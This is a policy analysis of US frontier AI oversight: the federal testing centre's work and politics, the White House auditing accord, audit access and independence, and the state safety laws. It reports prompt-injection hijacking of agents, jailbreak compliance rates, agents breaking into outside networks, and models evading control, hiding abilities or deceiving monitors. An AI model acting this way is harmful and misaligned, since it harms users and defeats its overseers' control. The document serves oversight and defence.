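In 2025, the centre's testing led OpenAI to fix two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser and other software on a customer's behalf. OpenAI had given the centre early access, and the centre's staff later attacked the released version. By combining the flaws with a trick that made the agent follow an attacker's instructions, they could take control of the agent's session about half the time and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer was logged in. OpenAI wrote that September that it had fixed the flaws within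 one business day. The centre's work made the product safer, but customers were already using it before the fix.

The centre's best-known report is about models it could not test before release. In September 2025 NIST announced an evaluation of several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. The centre compared three of them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all the benchmarks, and on software engineering and hacking it solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap.

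In security tests using a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in content they encountered. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

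A company choosing a model for its customer service agent should care about the hijacking result. The jailbreak figures are less informative about a determined attacker, who can download open weights and train the refusals out of them. The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American ones. Lutnick presented the report as proof of American dominance in AI. The findings suited the department the centre belongs to, which doesn't make the numbers wrong, but readers will want to know whether the centre could have published the opposite.

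### The order to stop publishing

The week after Trump signed the June 2026 order, officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the agencies carried it out. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. White House officials had already made the centre take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre continued testing internally. OpenAI was among the companies that spoke up for it. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing.

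Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) slightly overstates the change when it says the centre has since "stopped publishing its research". The centre's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, after officials had given the instruction. UK AISI also lists a joint assessment with the centre of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and it concluded that Kimi K3 trails the leading American models.

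The centre also still issues guidance. In October it published NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies to handle "control incidents" during training or testing. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The document advises companies to monitor for unexpected activity, shut it down, keep the evidence, and strengthen containment before they let the agents resume work. It also advises them to notify the government and share information with the public. Both are good advice, though the second is awkward because the centre had been told not to share its own assessments.

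The exceptions suggest that the administration is mainly withholding what the centre knows about American models. There are decent reasons to withhold some of this. A report that describes how a model found a flaw in a power company's software could help an attacker, and companies may share less if they expect it to be published. But the 2024 reports gave scores and general descriptions that were of little use to attackers. Publication also lets other researchers check the centre's methods. It shows customers and Congress the problems a developer has decided not to fix, and this embarrassment is one of the few ways to put pressure on developers under a voluntary system.

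### Money, leadership and influence

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The British institute gets about eight times as much, according to the Associated Press, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding at almost six times the American centre's and its staff at more than three times. The American centre does have good people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models do what their users intend.

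Its leadership has been less stable. In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. It had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official described Fall's appointment as temporary from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head since Fall's resignation, and the centre still had no permanent director as of early November.

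The centre also had little influence on the most important federal decisions about frontier models in 2026. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department imposed the June export controls, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members, in which the test results mattered little. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable describe several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. The centre may have found some that the companies left out, but customers would not see that work in the system cards, where they would look for it.

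### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be a looser form of the same plan.

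Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects to the general practice of treating model safety as a matter of national security. He thinks it encourages secrecy and draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

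Others think that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence is fairly good. In June, when the centre had some distance from the White House, its evidence was largely ignored. In Britain, the institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer considers the institute more influential across government than its American counterpart. The argument about money is weaker, because Congress sets the budget and members of both parties already want to raise it.

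The Commerce Department never gave the centre much protection. White House officials removed Burns and stopped the reports while the centre formally answered to Lutnick. Reporting directly to the White House therefore takes away less independence than it might seem to. But it does mean that a scientist who is told to change a result can no longer appeal to a commerce secretary with his own standing in the cabinet.

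The centre's independence also matters to developers. A company that gives the government a model without safeguards reveals the worst the model can do. In 2026 the same administration restricted one company's models and fought that company in court. If executives think officials will use test results in an unrelated dispute, they can send fewer models or send them later, and the voluntary agreements give the centre no way to object.

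On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The bill, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

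The bill has not become law. If it does, a commerce secretary could no longer close the centre or turn it into something else on his own authority. The White House would still determine whether the public sees the centre's test results, unless Congress also required the centre to publish them.

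## The White House accord and outside auditing

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord deals mainly with the controls that companies build around their models and the outsiders they hire to check those controls, whereas the testing centre examines the models themselves.

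Six executives signed the accord: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the same White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft does have a testing agreement with the government, but two of the signers, Meta and Nvidia, have no publicly known one.

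The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but its text contains no penalty for a company that ignores it.

### Four layers on one page

Trump posted the accord's text on his social network, Truth Social, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits".

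Companies that signed the accord first promise "robust internal controls" that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developer intends. The monitoring runs through training and deployment and covers "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The controls must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the most demanding promise in the document because a company breaks it if its AI agent breaks into another firm's network, however good the company's monitoring was. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins of this kind before they signed.

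An internal team then checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Large banks have similar teams, which are separate from the staff whose work they check. The accord does not require this separation, so a company could fill the team with the engineers who built the controls.

Next, the company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company addresses their findings.

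The accord's design closely resembles the way American public companies check their accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The law requires managers to maintain controls over financial reporting, an outside firm to test those controls at larger companies, and a committee of independent directors to hire and oversee that firm. But the law also created a public board to inspect the audit firms and set prison terms for executives who knowingly certify false accounts, and the accord has no equivalent of either.

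None of the four layers is tied to a model's release. The phrase "training and deployment" is broad enough to cover a company's internal use of its models, which is a strength. However, a company could release a model before its auditor had started work, and the accord does not make a bad finding grounds for delaying the release. In July 2023, by contrast, companies promised the Biden White House that they would have outsiders test their most powerful models before release. The accord adds a check on the company itself, which those promises lacked, but it is weaker on pre-release testing.

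### The dates set in December

On December 3, 2026, administration officials met representatives of the signatories to discuss how to carry out the accord. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it had bought earlier that year. The broadcaster CNA lists the dates the White House announced afterwards.

By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors, and announce a process for implementing the technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance with the accord.

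Oddly, the companies hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for an auditor to apply. An auditor could use that month to help write the standards, and its experience would probably improve them. But it would then be checking its own work, which rules on financial auditing forbid for good reason.

The companies also have no deadline for a first audit report, and the December deadline for controls requires them only to announce a process. A company could meet every deadline and still have audited nothing by February. It is unclear whether all six companies will share the same minimum standards or each will write its own.

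Even so, the dates improve on the original text, which had none. It is easier to establish whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31 than whether its controls are "robust". This helps the public only if the companies name their auditors, which the announced terms do not require.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials at the December meeting belong to the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump announced on October 4. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no statutory authority. It can coordinate agencies and talk to companies but cannot compel them.

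Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term, and Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton has pointed to the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve as guides for AI. Both agencies rely on firms to manage their own risks but can also punish those firms.

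The Force first met on October 15 and adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes the Force's structure. Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead a separate working group on the accord.

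The Force must report to Trump within 120 days on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology will prepare a study of the risks. The charter reportedly also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. According to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, but it planned "protocols and mechanisms" for companies to report such incidents.

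The Force exists for only 120 days. If officials count from the first meeting, its term ends around February 12, 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the dates set in December. Unless Trump extends it, the group overseeing the accord could disband before any auditor has delivered a report. The short term supports the complaint by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that the Force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

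### Auditing controls and evaluating models

Auditing a company's controls is different from evaluating its model. An evaluator might place an AI agent in a sealed test environment, give it a reason to escape, and count how often it succeeds. An auditor would check whether the company records its agents' network traffic as it promised, whether anyone reads the alerts, and how staff responded to the most recent alert.

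A model may be harmless even if its developer's controls are careless, or unfit for release even if those controls work perfectly. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" blurs the difference between auditing controls and evaluating a model, but whichever the company hires must assess the controls, which is an auditor's job. In December the White House described the job as monitoring "model safety", which sounds more like evaluation. Companies could reasonably choose either reading, and the results would not be comparable.

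Researchers had worked on the design of such audits before the accord. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues considered reviews in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, which is its published plan for finding and managing dangerous abilities. They expected such reviews to increase compliance, but also warned of costs, security risks and damage to reputations. Brundage and colleagues went further in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), calling for auditors with deep access to non-public information to verify companies' claims and also judge their practices against outside standards.

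This difference matters for the accord because checking whether controls operate "as intended" can show that a company broke its own rules, but not that the rules are too weak. If a company builds a filter to block half of all requests for help with a biological weapon, and the filter blocks half, the company passes. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", which could eventually give auditors something better to test against than each company's own rules. For now, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common testing method and no common auditor appointed by the government.

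### How much an auditor can see

An auditor's conclusions also depend on the kind of access the auditor has. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes between querying a model, examining its internal workings, and seeing related documents and data. The table shows how much each kind of access adds to an audit.

| What the auditor gets | What it can find out | What it may still miss |
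|---|---|---|
| The public version of a model | Whether an ordinary user can get dangerous help | What the model can do if someone removes its safeguards |
| A version without safeguards, with the model's written reasoning | The underlying abilities, and some signs that the model recognises a test | Abilities that the model hides without mentioning them in its reasoning |
| The weights and the model's internal activity | What further training could bring out, and some hidden behaviour | How staff use the model inside the company |
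| Logs, incident records, internal test results and interviews with staff | Whether the controls ran and whether people acted on warnings | Events that the company never recorded |

An audit of controls depends most on access to company records, such as records of incidents. An auditor with the weights but no incident records could learn a lot about a model and still not know whether the company ignored an alarm. More access creates risk, because a careless auditor could leak trade secrets or help a thief steal the weights. A company can reduce that risk by having auditors work on its premises and use its machines, so the risk is a weak reason to refuse access altogether.

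The accord has no terms on access. A week earlier, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, had called for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. The United States did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The leaders' statement is no more binding than the accord, but it does address access, which determines whether an audit is useful.

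Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. At level 1, an auditor examines a company's systems for a limited time. At level 4, verification is continuous and rigorous enough to be reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A company could satisfy the accord with an audit that reaches none of these levels, and its customers might not know.

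### Who hires the auditor

Under the accord, each company picks its auditor, pays it and can presumably dismiss it. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes this free choice as an advantage because the government does not have to license auditors. Licensing can be slow, and officials who control the list of auditors could use it against companies they dislike. But an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to go easy on its client.

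The best evidence of how serious this problem can be comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent re-tests found that 59% did.

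For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and re-tested some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they expected honest reports.

Audits of AI companies are harder to check than audits of Gujarati factories. A chimney reading has a right answer that a second inspector can check in an afternoon, whereas two competent auditors could disagree about an AI company's controls. Random assignment is also difficult when only a few organisations have the necessary skills. But the signatories could easily copy the payment arrangement by contributing to a common fund. They could also let only the independent board committee dismiss an auditor, and publish the reasons for any dismissal.

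Auditors can lose independence even when they are not paid. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, got unusually detailed information from OpenAI for its August 2025 report on GPT-5. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. To its credit, METR disclosed this condition. The condition may have changed nothing important, but readers cannot tell what a company would have refused to approve. A contract could instead let the company remove only trade secrets and security details, and require the auditor to mark each removal.

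### Who reads the report

Someone with the power to act on the audit has to read it, and the accord gives that role to the board committee. Such a committee can be powerful. OpenAI has had one since 2024 that can delay a release over safety concerns. At Meta, however, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him. The accord also does not define "independent" for directors or auditors.

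The accord does not require a company to share its audit report with anyone outside the company. It says the four layers would give customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", but customers cannot draw much confidence from a report they never see. A company could keep security details private, publish a summary of the standard used, the auditors' access, the main findings and any unresolved problems, and give the full report to the government. Some states have begun to set their own rules. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the accord with Illinois's requirement for safety audits and a new California process for validating auditors.

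### Evaluators inside the company

A couple of weeks before they signed the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had offered more than it includes. On September 12, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that AI companies embed third-party evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators on its own and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment.

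An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period instead of arriving for a scheduled audit. This is useful because much of what an auditor wants to know about happens between visits. Staff may start using a new model internally months before release, switch off a monitor that slows their work, or shorten a test when the launch date gets close. A visiting auditor will find these things only if someone wrote them down. An evaluator who sits in on the meetings is much more likely to learn of them, and can raise a problem while the company still has time to fix it.

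American bank regulators have long kept examiners on site at the largest banks. These examiners see a lot, but they also get used to their surroundings. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. Those examiners had a legal right to access, so an AI evaluator who relies on a company's invitation is in a weaker position. To make up for this, a company could agree to rotate its evaluators and let them report serious concerns to the government without asking permission.

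In November, Anthropic and OpenAI also joined a declaration with eight other AI companies and six countries, including France and Canada. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that no government, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

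Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore accepted three overlapping sets of promises, while Google and Meta have accepted only one of the three, the accord. Voluntary oversight tends to be most extensive at the companies most willing to accept it, which may not be the ones that need it most.

### The case for self-policing

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, Axios, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." There are respectable arguments for self-policing, most obviously speed, since the companies are to have auditors 93 days after signing and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would require them. The speed argument is weaker than it looks, because the slow part of creating a binding duty is getting the legal power from Congress, and the duty can start quickly when that power already exists. In January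 2024, the Commerce Department sent out its first compulsory survey of AI developers 88 days after Biden's order, though that survey only collected information, which is easier than setting up an audit.

A better argument for relying on the accord is that the companies know their models and internal systems far better than officials do, and a rule that prescribed particular tests in 2026 could be useless by 2028. Cato also values the accord's flexibility, since each company can change its controls as models change. But a company's expertise qualifies it to design its controls, not to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. A law could leave the technical details to companies and auditors while still requiring an audit, access to records and a published summary.

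Defenders of the accord also argue that it has more legal force than it appears. Cato suggests that the FTC could punish companies that break a public promise, and Clayton told CNBC that enforcement against AI wrongdoing would go through the FTC or the Justice Department. The FTC could show deception more easily if a company falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor than if it claimed to have "robust" controls. Ferguson is in an awkward position because he chairs the FTC, which would bring the case, and also helps lead the group that is trying to keep the companies cooperating.

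Courts could also give the accord some force. A person suing for negligence must show that a company failed to take reasonable care, and judges and juries often look at what others in the industry do. If six leading developers hire outside auditors, a plaintiff could cite that as evidence that a seventh should have done the same. Cato adds that audit records would help courts tell a reckless company from one that had a true accident.

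However, courts do not have to accept common practice as reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tug companies supplied them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. A court could therefore find the accord's measures inadequate. It could also give too much weight to a company passing an audit based on a weak standard, and the accord would then protect companies more than the public.

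Another drawback of negligence law is that the victim has to trace the harm to a company and prove it. A person who falls ill in an epidemic may never learn that an AI model helped to cause it. The prospect of lawsuits may also make audits worse. Because the other side in a lawsuit can demand a damning report, lawyers may advise companies to ask for vague ones, or to commission the audit through a law firm and claim that it is confidential legal advice. A legal duty to give the report to a regulator would make both tactics much less useful.

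Cato objects that, under the accord, companies still don't know when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene. The export controls that Commerce imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026 show why this matters to them. A company could pass every audit and still lose the right to sell its model, because the accord doesn't limit what officials can do under other laws.

### Competitors setting standards together

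The promise to meet regularly and set standards carries legal risk because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns and report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies agree to. Competitors often write technical standards together, and courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against any harm to competition. An agreement on how to log an agent's actions, or on what an audit report should contain, would probably survive a legal challenge. An agreement not to release models above some level of capability before the summer would be far riskier, because it would directly limit what customers can buy. A standard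 could also cause trouble if it were so expensive to meet that it kept small developers out of the market without making anyone safer.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had stopped its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is too dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down could expect this case to be cited against them.

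Trump's signature on the accord does not protect them either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their plan to buy up surplus gasoline. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity because they had not obtained approval in the way Congress required. The Justice Department and the FTC may well choose not to sue over an agreement the president signed, but private plaintiffs can still sue and collect three times their losses.

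To reduce their antitrust risk, the companies can ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, although its answer does not bind private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to impose the reporting duty, also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they join a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government under set procedures. The accord does not mention the Act.

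Until someone settles the matter, the companies' lawyers will probably steer the meetings towards safe subjects such as the format of reports. The companies would then avoid discussing which test results should make all of them hold back a model, although coordination would help most there, because a developer that delays alone may lose customers to one that does not. Congress could largely remove the problem by setting the same minimum duties for every developer, since obeying the same law does not amount to an agreement between companies.

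## State laws and the federal effort to override them

Congress has set no safety duties for developers of frontier AI models, but California, New York and Illinois have. Their laws require companies to disclose a good deal about how they handle dangerous models, but do not give any official the power to stop a release.

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. In 2024 he had vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) calls a stricter version of the same law. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

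*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's order used the same number, but California also counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

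The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
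- a model evading the control of its developer or user

California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. The state leaves these choices to the company, but if a company writes that it will not release a model above a certain level of capability, that promise becomes legally binding.

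The company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change along with a justification. It could therefore relax a rule, release a model the old rule would have held back, and publish the change a few weeks later.

The requirement most closely tied to release is a transparency report, which a developer must publish "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers only have to include basic information, such as intended uses and restrictions. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can publish the report at the moment of release, so they don't have to give anyone outside the company a chance to object first.

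The duty to publish a report can start before a model's public launch, because "deploy" means making the model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company that gave banks early access so that they could fix their software, as described in the June order, would probably have to publish its report at that point. Giving the model to the federal testing centre would not trigger the duty.

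SB 53 also covers internal deployment, which the June order barely addresses. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. The summaries are confidential, and the office cannot order a company to change what it is doing.

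Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without an injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When AI agents break into other companies' networks, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in 2026, the incident could easily fall outside this definition.

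According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers narrowed several incident categories late in the process and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) lets only the state attorney general sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

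The law's whistleblower rules may matter more than its fines, because employees can often tell whether a company follows its published framework, which officials cannot learn from reading it. The law bars developers from punishing employees who work on these risks for telling state or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

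### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and on March 27, 2026, she signed the amended version, which drops the ban. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended law closely tracks SB 53 in many respects.

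The amended law uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The original covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Large developers must publish a safety framework and issue transparency reports, and California's duty to summarise risks from internal use appears to carry over as well. MultiState describes the final law as weaker than earlier drafts because it lacks third-party audits and whistleblower protections.

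New York's law sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's and better equips the state to supervise developers. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and large developers pay for it. The office can write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so it could fill in detail as the technology changes without waiting for the legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, though Hochul's office had announced up to $3 million for repeat violations when she first signed the law.

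### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It copies most of SB 53 and adds an annual independent audit. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the audit has no equivalent in California or New York.

The audits and the duty to have a safety framework both begin on January 1, 2028. The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted copies of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to work on site and take no notes away. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings.

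The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The White House accord has no comparable terms on access or publication, but both the Illinois audit and the accord's test a company mainly against its own rules.

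SB 315 also contains the closest thing in American law to a licence for frontier AI. From January 1, 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not the model's safety. Developers that don't file face a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. Breaches of SB 315's main duties carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

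### California's scheme for auditors

Illinois will need auditors who can assess frontier developers, and few exist. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits but delayed them until 2030 to let the profession grow, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law dropped the requirement. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about auditors instead.

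SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency will consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence, and it must have a procedure for suspending or removing them. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to hire one. Doing so may help them in court, because an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

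AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the same agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. SB 813 describes covered audits as those that check the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the registry.

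Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, when California's criteria will still be new and its registry a year away. Eventually, though, a company that wanted its audit under the White House accord to be credible could pick a designated organisation, and customers would have some basis for telling a competent auditor from one that simply goes along with the company.

### What the state duties amount to

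| Duty | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois | Does it apply before release? | Is it only disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Since 2026 | Yes | From 2028 | Yes, it covers the decision to release | No, the company must follow it |
| Transparency report on a new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before release or at the same moment | Yes |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months by default | Appears to match California | Every three months by default | It can, but is not tied to release | Yes, and confidential |
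| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | It can, but is not tied to release | Yes |
| Independent audit | Optional; covered auditors must register from 2029 | No | Every year from 2028 | Not tied to release | No, the company must admit an auditor |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | No | Not a safety test in any case | From 2027 | Yes | Yes |
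| Ban on releasing an unsafe model | No | No | No | – | – |

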